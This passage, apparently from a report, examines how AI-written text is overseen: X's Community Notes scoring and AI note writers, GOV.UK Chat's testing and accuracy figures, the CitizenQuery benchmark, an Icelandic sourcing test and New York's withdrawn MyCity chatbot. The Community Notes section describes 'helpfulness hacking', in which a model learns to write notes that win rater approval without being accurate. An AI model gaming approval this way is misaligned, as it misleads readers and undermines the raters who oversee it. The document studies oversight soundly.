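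Requiring someone to hold editorial responsibility provides some protection. The guidelines expect publishers to make that person's or organisation's identity and contact details easy to find, so someone can be held accountable for a bad review. Records of the reviews would make the exemption easier to police. Dang and Nguyen recommend that universities log how long each check took and what the checker changed. A regulator with such a log could see that one reviewer had approved 1,000 drafts in 17 hours and have some of them checked again. The guidelines do not require such a log for the exemption.

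## Rating by volunteers: AI-written Community Notes

X publishes the ratings that decide whether a Community Note appears, so anyone can count how many people rated it. Readers can't do this with a publisher's editorial review. Unlike English Wikipedia, X also accepts AI-written text for Community Notes.

### How the scoring works

New contributors start by rating other people's notes. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), they gain points when their rating matches the note's eventual status and lose points when it doesn't. At 5 points they may write their own notes. A rating of Helpful counts as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0.

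According to X's help page, a note appears if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful, so a majority of favourable ratings is not enough. The algorithm infers these points of view from past ratings, giving similar numbers to people who tend to like the same notes. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that negative numbers mostly correspond to left-leaning raters and positive numbers to right-leaning ones.

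The algorithm predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- *μ* is the overall mean.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency, or tendency to rate any note as helpful.
- *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness, which serves as its score.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if both lean the same way and negative if they lean in opposite directions.

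The algorithm chooses the values that bring the predictions closest to the actual ratings. If a note's ratings split along political lines, the algorithm attributes the split to viewpoints, and the note's helpfulness score stays low.

Suppose a post falsely claims that the county council has abolished its free bus pass. One proposed note says the pass still exists and accuses the opposition of scaremongering. Another gives the age limit and links to the council's page. Ten people rate both notes, eight with a viewpoint of +1 and two with a viewpoint of −1. The overall mean rating is 0.4, and none of the raters is especially lenient or strict.

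| | Helpful ratings from the eight | Helpful ratings from the two | Average rating | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note with the accusation | 8 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.5 | 0.10 |
| Note with the age limit | 6 | 2 | 0.8 | −0.125 | 0.475 |

Both notes have the same average rating, but in this simple case the score is the midpoint between the two sides' averages minus 0.4, regardless of how many people are on each side. For the note with the accusation, the averages are 1 and 0, so the midpoint is 0.5 and the score is 0.10. For the other note, the averages are 0.75 and 1, so the midpoint is 0.875 and the score is 0.475.

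The threshold for showing a note is 0.40, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), which ran the core of X's open-source code. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues give the same figure for the December 2022 code in *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), but warn that the live system makes other adjustments. Only the note with the age limit would reach that threshold. Notes with clearly negative scores become "Not Helpful", and those in between stay at "Needs More Ratings", where only contributors can see them.

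### How AI writers joined

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed that people and language models should both write notes but only people should rate them. Three of the nine authors worked on Community Notes at X. They argued that the public's trust in a note depends on who rates it, regardless of who wrote it. They also warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that persuade raters without being accurate.

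X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry rules. Before volunteers see any of its work, an AI writer must submit 50 notes that pass three automatic tests. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must be free of harassment and abuse. The third test uses a small language model to predict whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion.

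None of these tests establishes whether a note is true or whether its links support it. By summer 2026, 65 accounts had started the process and 32 of them had published notes for rating.

X then limits how many notes each AI writer may submit daily, based on its success rate. This rate is the number of notes rated Helpful minus the number rated Not Helpful, divided by all the notes that count. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Human writers have no quota based on this rate. They would score about 1.4%, since 10.4% of their notes with enough ratings become Helpful and 9.0% become Not Helpful.

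### A field test of AI-written notes

Li and Bakker, who had also worked on the 2025 proposal, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One language model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The second model wrote no note for 29.0% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and for 6.9% because there was too little evidence.

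The researchers compared the AI writer's notes with those that people wrote on the same posts. In total, 42,521 volunteers gave 108,169 ratings, and they could see which notes were written by AI.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of notes | 1,614 | 1,332 |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Helpful, so shown to the public | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Not Helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
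| Undecided | 85.81% | 77.85% |

Li and Bakker warn against concluding that the human notes were better. X offered a post to the AI writer only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note immediately. On the 814 posts that had both kinds, 66.0% of the human notes came first. Late notes collect fewer ratings, and the algorithm pulls a note's score towards zero when it has few ratings.

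For illustration, suppose this pull has the same effect as adding five exactly average ratings. A note that both sides rate 0.5 above the average would then score 0.33 after 10 ratings, 0.41 after 22 and 0.46 after 51. After 10 ratings it would still be below the threshold, even though volunteers like it equally well throughout.

To allow for this, the researchers looked at individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among centrist and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. The AI notes therefore had support across the political spectrum.

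Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. Slightly more AI notes passed the threshold, but that difference could be due to chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave both the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%.

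Raters can add tags to explain their choice. They credited AI notes with good sources more often (58.2% of favourable ratings, compared with 51.2% for human notes) and called them biased or argumentative less often. They also tagged more AI notes as unnecessary, often because the AI writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally. There was no clear difference in how often raters called notes incorrect (24.0% of at least partly unfavourable ratings for AI notes, compared with 22.6% for human notes).

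### The Community Writer and the 86% growth

The largest AI writer on X is SpaceXAI's own Community Writer, which wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became Helpful in four weeks of June 2026. The paper about it has six authors, all of whom work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they are evaluating their own product, although they have published its code.

The Community Writer also overcame the late start that held back Li and Bakker's writer. When it and someone else both proposed a note on a post, its note came first 60% of the time. X gives successful AI writers larger lists of posts, including ones that few users have flagged, so they can start sooner. The median post was about three hours old in the largest list and ten hours old in the smallest. Earlier research cited by Alimohammadi and colleagues found that reposts fell by about 50% when a note appeared within 12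 hours, but by less than 10% when it took about 48 hours.

Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown per day grew by 86.0% between the start of September 2025 and 20 September 2026. This figure covers all notes by people and AI writers, so the growth can't be attributed to the Community Writer alone. Other changes on X during that period could also have contributed.

The researchers see AI notes as an addition to human ones. Among posts with a Helpful note, 42% had no note proposed by a person. The researchers take this to mean that volunteers saw the AI note and were satisfied with it, but some volunteers may never have seen the post.

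A rough calculation suggests that AI notes also replaced some human notes. For every 100 notes X showed a day before the AI writers arrived, it showed 186 a year later. At its June share of 52%, the Community Writer would have written about 97 of these. The other 89, which include notes by other AI writers, would be fewer than the 100 that people wrote before. The share and the growth come from different months, and people may have written less for other reasons.

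### Collaborative Notes

On 5 February 2026, X launched Collaborative Notes, which let volunteers help to improve an AI draft, as Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* reported. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, describe how it works:

1. A contributor with a good record of writing notes flags a post.
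2. Grok examines the post, the replies, any pictures or video and the existing notes, and then writes a draft.
3. Automatic filters reject drafts that are not in English, look like spam, have an unusual style or seem inaccurate to a language model. The system tries up to ten times.
4. Volunteers rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words. The algorithm needs at least five ratings before it can calculate a score.
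5. An AI system decides whether to revise the note and which suggestions to use. The new version counts as a new note, so it needs ratings of its own. The status becomes final after two weeks without a change.

De and colleagues used language models to sort the suggestions by type and judge which ones Grok had adopted. Grok adopted 37.7% of the criticisms of sources and 31.3% of the editorial corrections, but only 4% of the objections to using AI. Almost half of all suggestions contained neither a link nor a checkable claim.

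The feedback raised the notes' helpfulness scores between the first draft and the final version, and the gains were larger after more revisions. Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes in the same period.

A shortage of raters explains at least part of this. The median collaborative note had 5 raters, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. Miller and colleagues found that a note generally needs at least 10 ratings to become Helpful, so a typical collaborative note usually has too few ratings to be shown publicly, however good it is. Each revision also needs new ratings, and only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second.

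De and colleagues suggest carrying some of the earlier ratings forward, using people who rated both versions to estimate how the others would have rated the new one. This would save volunteers' time, but some of the support for a new sentence would come from people who had never read it.

### How much the volunteers decide

X shows an AI-written note only after people have rated it. In Li and Bakker's test, the public saw about one in eight AI notes, and would have seen all of them if there had been no raters. The oversight is more than nominal because the ratings make a large difference to what X publishes.

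Much of that difference, however, comes from notes receiving too few ratings. Volunteers rated only 1.12% of the AI notes Not Helpful, and most of the rest stayed undecided. Across all writers in June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than 10 ratings, which was too few for them to appear, whatever the volunteers thought of them.

AI systems also determine which AI drafts volunteers see. In June, the Community Writer's largest list contained 682,889 posts. A model that predicts which posts will receive a Helpful note kept 116,649 of them. After drafting and further automatic checks, the Community Writer submitted notes on 8,981 posts, and 946 of these posts received a Helpful note from it. The full list contained 73.4% of the posts on which people had written a Helpful note, but the filtered list contained only 55.8%. People can still write notes on the posts that the model discards.

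It is not known whether raters open the sources a note cites. X's public data contain each rating, its time and any tags, but the studies based on them don't measure clicks. A tag for good sources may mean that the rater read the page or only that they recognised a newspaper's name. Contributors volunteer to review notes, so they probably open more links than the searchers in Pew's study. But a rating would count the same whether the rater had read the sources or only the note.

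### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement between opposing sides is good evidence that a note isn't partisan but weaker evidence that it is true, because people who disagree about politics can share a mistake. A note that took the age limit from an outdated council page would look neutral and well sourced to both sides, so it could easily pass.

True notes can also fail. If one side rejects an accurate correction, its ratings follow the same pattern as those of the note with the accusation in the bus pass example. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings, along with data on political positions in 13 countries. They argue that the rule leaves too much polarising content without a note.

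Organised groups can also make a note lose its Helpful status. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note that refuted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached Helpful status within about three hours. Shadow of Ezra, the account that posted the claim, then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and after about a day the note lost its status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused this, but the Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals from this channel and another.

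In September 2022, X introduced points for raters whose ratings match a note's final status, which may make agreement between raters weaker evidence. If people rate a note as helpful because they expect others to, their agreement adds little independent evidence. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after 1 October 2022. The share of raters aligned with the minority viewpoint fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained in the minority moved closer to the centre. Elon Musk bought the platform that same month, which could also have changed how people rated. In the study, established raters shifted more than newcomers, which suggests that new members were not the only cause.

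One proposal would give more weight to raters whose judgments are consistent, even if they often disagree with the majority. This method predicted ratings better and would remove the penalty for dissent, but a consistent rater can still be wrong about the facts.

The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from a 2024 study, cited by Miller and colleagues, which found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Those notes predate X's AI writers. The Community Writer uses a version of Grok trained on notes that people had found helpful, and X rewards successful AI writers with larger quotas. Both practices encourage notes that win approval, which is the condition for helpfulness hacking. Miller and colleagues report how often volunteers approved the notes, how quickly the notes appeared and how many ratings they used, but not how many were accurate, so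 it is unknown how often volunteers catch errors in AI notes.

### When drafts grow faster than ratings

Suppose volunteers give 20,000 ratings a day and writers propose 1,000 notes. Each note receives 20 ratings on average, more than the 10 required for a decision. If AI writers raise the number of notes to 4,000, the average falls to 5, and if ratings are spread evenly, no note receives enough. Eight AI writers at the maximum quota could produce that many notes. Limited review capacity is a general problem, but here overload keeps notes from the public rather than leading volunteers to approve notes they haven't read.

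The quotas are only a partial defence. X calculates a 14-day success rate that ignores undecided notes with fewer than 10 ratings, so that AI writers are not penalised for choosing obscure posts. It also calculates a rate over the last 100 notes, and normally uses the higher of the two. An AI writer may therefore keep its quota even if its notes go undecided because volunteers are too busy to rate them.

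The Community Writer is designed to use fewer ratings. The model that discards unpromising posts saves volunteers from rating notes that were unlikely to succeed. Another model checks each published note's ratings every 60 seconds and deletes the note if it looks unlikely to become Helpful. This model accounts for the raters' viewpoints and can delete a note after only three ratings if its confidence is high enough.

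These measures appear to work as intended. The Community Writer wrote 41% of the notes but used only 22% of the ratings, so each of its notes took up about 40% as many ratings as a note from anyone else. Of the ratings its notes received, 29% went to notes that became Helpful, compared with 17% for notes by the best human writers. But fewer people also examine each AI draft. This matters little if the model deletes bad notes early, but it matters more if a persuasive note contains an error that raters would have noticed only after many ratings.

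Li and colleagues also proposed reusing notes that volunteers had already approved when the same claim appears in a new post. One set of ratings could then cover many posts, but someone would still need to check that the note fits each one. They suggested letting users vote against the match separately from voting on the note.

According to a public comment on Community Notes sent to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, X announced a trial of a new way of combining scores in November 2025, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly. A scoring rule that needed fewer ratings would show more notes sooner, but volunteers would have fewer chances to notice a mistake in each note before it appeared.

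## Testing by sample in government answer services

A government chatbot has to answer while someone waits, so it can't hold each answer back for approval the way X can hold back a note until enough people have rated it. GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), and users wanted it faster. If an official spent four minutes on each draft, as Liu and colleagues' judges did on each cited answer, people would wait more than 20 times as long, even if an official was always free.

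The workload would also become a problem if the service grew. GDS reported more than 15,000 questions in the seven weeks after a quiet release on 26 March 2026, which is about 300 a day, or 20 hours of checking. The government wants the chatbot to reduce demand on its helplines, which receive more than 100,000 calls a day. If a tenth of those callers asked the chatbot instead, checking the answers would take almost 100 people working full time.

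Officials oversee the system as a whole rather than check each answer. They test it before release, read samples of its conversations and use software to watch for problems while it runs. If they find a fault, they can change the system or withdraw it, but people will already have read the wrong answers.

### How GDS tests GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat uses one of Anthropic's Claude models. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes the service's early testing. Three phases took place inside government and included an exercise in which officials tried to make the system misbehave. A dozen members of the public then tried it, followed by 1,000 more. Experts scored the answers and the retrieved pages at each stage.

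The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for judging the system:

- groundedness: the answer keeps to the retrieved GOV.UK content
- relevance and answer rate: it addresses the question, and the system handles questions outside its scope correctly
- factual accuracy: every fact matches GOV.UK
- factual completeness: no necessary detail is missing
- reliability: performance and answers are consistent
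- reputational safety: the content is not inappropriate or inaccurate in a way that would embarrass the government.

An answer about the bus pass would fail on groundedness if it included a made-up ferry service, and on completeness if it left out the residence rule. None of the criteria covers an outdated GOV.UK page, because GOV.UK itself is the standard for accuracy.

Developers test each change to the system on a stored set of questions with ideal answers, and a language model scores the new answers. Content designers and subject experts from several departments read conversation logs and score them by hand. Once the system is running, monitoring software flags possible problems for people to review.

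A language model also screens every answer for advice, tone and quality before the user sees it, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, the transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in October 2025 for a pilot. The record's entry for "Human review" does not name an official. It states that users can see which pages informed the answer and should check them.

That makes the user the only person who reviews an answer before someone acts on it, and few people open the sources. The government's name may make them even less careful. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some test users thought answers could not be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK. Its *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes three introductory screens in the current app, one of which warns that AI can make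 mistakes and encourages people to check the sources.

### Where the 90% comes from

GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% in its latest. Its assessors call an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, so an answer that addresses only half of a question fails. This rule is stricter than the one in Oumi's test of search overviews, where an answer passed if it got the main fact right.

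GDS does not say which answers the 90% is based on. There were two large pilots:

| | Website pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed | 1,084, scored by hand | Answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope |

The app pilot in October 2025 was the later one, so its 1,338 questions are the most likely basis for the scores. But GDS could also have used its stored test questions, which it has not published. Scores on pilot questions are closer to a measure of real use than scores on stored questions, which show how well the system handles what its developers expected people to ask. The app pilot's users were volunteers with iPhones, however. GDS also doesn't say how many of the scores came from people and how many from a language model.

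It is also unclear whether the 90% accuracy figure includes questions the chatbot did not answer. GDS reports that the chatbot answered 88% of questions within scope. If the 90% covers only the answers given, about 79 out of 100 such questions get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none.

In March 2026 a minister, Baroness Lloyd, told Parliament that GDS assesses the chatbot through "structured user testing and independent evaluation" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The GDS posts on the testing mention experts from other departments and safety tests by the government's AI Security Institute, but no outside organisation that measured accuracy.

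### Tax questions and the limits of an average

As soon as the chatbot officially launched in May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), an outside body that publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, tested it with a series of common questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) gives examples of the answers. Asked whether someone with £5,000 in bank interest needed to file a tax return, the chatbot gave the right threshold and mentioned other reasons why a return might be necessary. Asked about giving a house to a sister, it said that no capital gains tax would arise, but the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due.

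The remaining example is harder to classify. A person with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to repay their winter fuel payment, and the chatbot's answer began with a confident no. The £35,000 threshold applies to total taxable income, so the answer is wrong for anyone with that pension and more than £2,000 of other taxable income. Further down, the chatbot suggested checking the threshold and linked to the guidance. Assessors might disagree on whether this is enough to pass the answer, depending on how strict they are, so an accuracy score depends partly on who does the scoring.

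Dan Neidle, the founder of Tax Policy Associates, asked the government's new AI chatbot whether a pay rise from £99,000 to £100,000 would affect tax-free childcare. According to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*, the chatbot answered that the scheme had no upper income limit, although parents lose eligibility above £100,000. The minister for digital government, Ian Murray, replied that the chatbot had been "tested to essentially destruction" and was much more accurate than people. To test the comparison with people, someone would have to put the same questions to the chatbot and to call centre staff, and score both sets of answers by the same rule.

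In *Government launches AI chatbot*, published by the consumer organisation Which?, a journalist describes an answer about rental income that was correct but incomplete. It left out that landlords must choose between a £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses, and that mortgage interest is not a simple deduction. The chatbot refused to answer a question about reducing inheritance tax.

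These tests don't disprove the 90% figure. Tax experts know which rules catch people out, and journalists have reason to publish the worst answers. LITRG thought accuracy on tax was below 90% but acknowledged that its sample was much smaller, and it did not give the number of questions. Chance has a large effect in small samples. If a system is right 90% of the time, about 7% of tests with ten random questions will still produce three or more wrong answers.

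For larger samples, there is a standard formula for the margin of error. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen answers is accurate, the true share will be within

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

of the result in about 95% of samples. With 90% accuracy and 1,338 answers, the margin is 1.6 percentage points. If only 60 of those answers concern tax, the margin for tax is 7.6 points, so a score of 90% on them would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 82% to 98%.

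High overall accuracy can also hide poor accuracy on one subject. Suppose the chatbot gets 24 of the 60 tax questions wrong, an error rate of 40%. It could make another 110 errors in the other 1,278 answers and still score 90% overall. GDS describes its figure as accuracy "across all topics" and has published no breakdown by topic, although tax was among the subjects people asked about most after the release in March.

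The margin of error accounts only for chance differences in which answers are sampled. It doesn't cover assessors missing errors, or pilot users asking easier questions than the wider public would.

People who rely on a wrong answer bear most of the cost. Which? explains that they still owe the tax and may have to pay a penalty. The tax authority, HMRC, can be bound by its own wrong advice, but only if relying on it was reasonable and enforcing the law would be extremely unfair. Which? thinks a chatbot error is unlikely to qualify, since the app repeatedly tells people to check its answers.

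### How many correct answers prove a low error rate

For some subjects, one wrong answer in ten is too many. Suppose a department wants to show that fewer than 1% of the answers about a benefit are wrong. How many randomly sampled answers must it check if it finds no errors?

If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the probability that *n* answers were all right would be 0.99^*n*. For 100 answers this is still 37%, so finding no errors in 100 is weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. The probability first falls below 5% at 299 answers, so a department that finds no errors in 299 can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

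Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If a sample of *n* answers contains no errors, the highest plausible error rate is about 3/*n*. If the department checks the answers to 60 tax questions and finds no mistakes, that limit is 5%. To lower it to 0.1%, the department would need to check about 3,000 answers and find no errors.

A system that meets the standard can still fail such a test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted level, a sample of 299 answers will be free of errors only 22% of the time. A department that finds one error can extend the sample, but it then needs 473 answers in total, or 628 if it finds two errors. It should fix these numbers in advance, because if it keeps sampling until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

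The GOV.UK home page divides guidance into 16 subjects. Checking a sample of 299 answers for each would mean reviewing 4,784 answers, which would take about 320 hours at four minutes an answer. A national service could manage that, but the results would apply only to the version tested. GDS built the chatbot so that it can switch to new language models, and guidance pages change constantly. Repeating the full test after every change would take far more time.

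### The CitizenQuery benchmark

A shared set of test questions lets anyone compare systems without waiting for users to ask something. In February 2026 the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, and its partners published such a set for UK government information, called CitizenQuery-UK. It contains 22,066 pairs of questions and reference answers, which a language model wrote from 2,781 GOV.UK pages (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*). The questions are written in the style of online forums, as if by invented people of different ages, incomes and levels of education.

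The researchers tested 11 language models on up to 7,355 of the questions. One of the 11, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, also split every model's answers into atomic claims and judged whether the reference answers supported them, which may have inflated its own score. The score combines two figures:

- precision, the share of the answer's claims that the reference answer supports
- recall, the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer, up to a maximum of 1.

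The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the reference answer has 8 facts and a model's answer contains 12 claims, 6 of them supported, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.75 and the score is 0.6.

The rule for recall counts how many claims are supported but not whether they cover all the facts in the reference answer. Suppose the reference answer is that bus pass applicants must be 66 and have lived in the county for six months. A model that replies "There is a minimum age, it is 66, and people of 66 can apply" makes three supported claims and gets a perfect score, even though it leaves out the residence requirement.

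Majithia and colleagues found that claims within an answer rarely overlapped, which would make this uncommon, but their results leave some doubt. Claude-4.5-Haiku made about 17 more claims per answer than the reference answers had facts, yet its average score was 0.87, which is possible only if the judge accepted at least 77% of its claims on average. The reference answers average about 500 characters, so either many claims repeated the same facts or the judge accepted claims too readily.

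With a basic prompt, median scores were high, from 0.86 to 0.96, but the averages were lower, from 0.75 to 0.87, because some answers scored very badly. ChatGPT 5.2, for example, had a median of 0.96 and an average of 0.81. A user of such a model would usually get a good answer but have no warning of the bad ones. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* (2026) describes an answer from Llama 3.1 8B containing the false claim that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, which could lead a parent to go to court unnecessarily.

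Shortening the answers did not solve the problem. When the researchers gave the models three sample answers to imitate, six models produced shorter answers, and five of those six scored lower.

The models almost never declined to answer. With the basic prompt, they refused between 0% and 1.4% of questions, and some of these refusals may actually be valid answers, because the detection software wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150. Every question in the set has an answer on GOV.UK, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model answers a question that has none. But the models still answered questions even where they scored badly. The Open Data Institute argues that giving no advice on questions like these is better than giving bad advice.

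The models were also tested without search, while GOV.UK Chat retrieves the relevant guidance before it answers, so these scores are a poor guide to its accuracy. The reference answers need checking too. Three people reviewed the same sample of 100 pairs. Even if all 100 had been correct, the rule of three would show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3% of the reference answers were wrong.

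### Iceland's test of curated and open sources

A service that wants its chatbot to indicate when it lacks an answer can restrict it to approved sources. Researchers in Iceland measured the drawbacks of this restriction. Evrópuvefur, a government-funded but editorially independent website at the University of Iceland, answers questions about the European Union. Its staff prepared an AI version before the referendum of 29 August 2026 on resuming membership talks.

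The preprint *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a public AI information service before its release. The researchers had a language model write 287 questions based on the public debate. Google's Gemini then answered each question twice, once from about 670 expert-written articles on the service's website and once from the open web. One of the four researchers works for the organisation that runs the website.

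Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers, some more than once, for a total of 551 evaluations. They judged each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and separately flagged sources they considered unfit.

| | Curated articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Factually accurate, all evaluations | 71.0% | 80.7% |
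| Factually accurate, where the question was answered | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable with minor edits, all evaluations | 52.4% | 67.3% |
| Publishable with minor edits, where the question was answered | 87% | 72% |
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |

The curated version failed mostly by declining to answer. The articles date from 2011 to 2013, so they contained nothing about recent events, and 87% of the answers that failed to address the question included a statement that the material was insufficient. When the articles covered a question, the answers were more often fit to publish than those from the web. The difference in accuracy, 89% to 85%, could be due to chance.

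The figures for flagged sources are not directly comparable. Reviewers could flag a web page only as untrustworthy or irrelevant, and a curated article only as outdated, because editors had already approved it. The 35% for web answers is still a problem by itself. With 187 web answers, the margin of error is about 7 points, so at least a quarter of such answers probably cite a source that these reviewers would reject. The two most common written objections were that a page came from a partisan outlet and that it was an opinion piece. Reviewers could see which version they were judging, which may have influenced them.

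An ordinary quality check would have caught only some of these sources. Web answers with a flagged source did about as well as other web answers at addressing the question, staying within scope and avoiding invented content. Reviewers were willing to publish 47% of them, compared with 81% of the others, so they noticed something those criteria did not cover.

Listing trusted websites in the model's instructions had little effect, raising the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%. Restricting the search itself would have been much more reliable, though Einarsson and colleagues worry about a public body deciding what people may read.

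The reviewers received about €10 for each answer, so the 551 evaluations cost roughly €5,800. At that price, evaluating 299 answers in each of GOV.UK's 16 subjects would cost about €50,000. The Icelandic reviewers also edited 103 answers and marked them as ready for publication. A service could store approved answers for its most common questions and check only the rest by sampling.

GOV.UK Chat is closer to the curated version, but its collection is far larger and more current, which probably explains why it answers 88% of questions within scope. Official sources can still be wrong. The US government launched its own chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026, and the doctor Céline Gounder asked it 37 health questions for CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. Many answers were accurate, including those on emergencies. But when she asked in three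 ways whether newborns should have a hepatitis B vaccination, the chatbot each time prioritised official fact sheets from December 2025, which no longer recommended it for every newborn. A federal judge had suspended that change in March. An assessor who compared the answers only with the fact sheets would have marked all three correct.

### Checking after release

Test results can go out of date even if nobody changes the system. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five consumer chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that answers changed from day to day. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* (2026) reports that several chatbots, when asked when England last won a major football trophy, gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. A test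 that asks each question once can miss these changes, so assessors need to repeat some questions.

GDS wrote in May that performance since the release matched the pilot, but gave no figure. Live results can be worse than a pilot's. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that spot checks on a Home Office tool for summarising asylum cases found higher error rates than the pilot had. Experts checked 0.3% of the summaries between April and July. Officials use that tool internally, but a public chatbot's error rate could also rise when its users change.

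Monitoring software can direct reviewers to likely errors, but they can't work out the overall error rate from its flags alone. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 100 errors, and the software flags 80 answers, of which 50 are wrong. Staff who read only the flagged answers will find 50 errors and may believe they have found nearly all of them. To learn about the other 50, they would also have to sample the 920 unflagged answers, of which about one in 18 is wrong.

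Fixing a chatbot's answers also takes longer than correcting a sentence on a web page. The chatbot covers too many subjects for GDS to patch it for particular questions, so GDS looks for improvements that work in general. It keeps questions and answers for 12 months but stores them separately from people's login identities. This protects privacy but may make it hard to warn someone who received a wrong answer.

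### MyCity and the power to withdraw

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its online services. In 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts their findings. The chatbot told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and suggested landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage and told shops they could refuse cash, which a city law had prohibited since 2020.

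Eric Adams, the mayor at the time, promised to fix the problems and kept the chatbot online. The city improved some answers and apparently limited the questions the chatbot would accept. It also added a warning not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice, so business owners using the chatbot to learn the law had to check its answers themselves.

The chatbot stayed online until early 2026, when a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was looking for savings to close a $12 billion budget gap. A member of his transition team who had read the news reports suggested cutting the chatbot. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, nearly two years after the errors became public.

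The journalists' small test was enough to reveal serious errors, but they could not withdraw the service. Adams could have withdrawn it but didn't. His successor did, and the main reason he gave in public was cost. A larger sample would not have changed this, because no error rate obliged anyone to act. The GDS posts on testing GOV.UK Chat don't include such a rate either.

A service could set an error limit before launch. If it expects 10% of answers to be wrong, it could have people check 300 random answers a week, and return to an earlier version or switch the chatbot off whenever they find more than 40 errors. At a true error rate of 10%, this would cause a false alarm about one week in 40. If the rate rose to 15%, each weekly check would have about a three in four chance of detecting the rise. At four minutes an answer, the checks would take 20 hours a week.

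## AI systems that help people check AI text

When staff check a weekly sample of answers by hand, the rest go unread. An AI checker, a system that judges text another AI system wrote, can read every answer. But it makes mistakes too, so the people running a service that uses one need to know how often the checker is wrong and when a person should take over.

### How an AI checker works

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, describe a checker built at Google DeepMind that takes one sentence at a time:

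1. It splits the sentence into atomic claims.
2. It searches the web for reputable evidence on each claim.
3. It selects quotations from the pages it finds.
4. It writes an explanation of whether the evidence supports each claim.
5. It labels each claim, and then the whole sentence, for example as accurate, inaccurate or unsupported.

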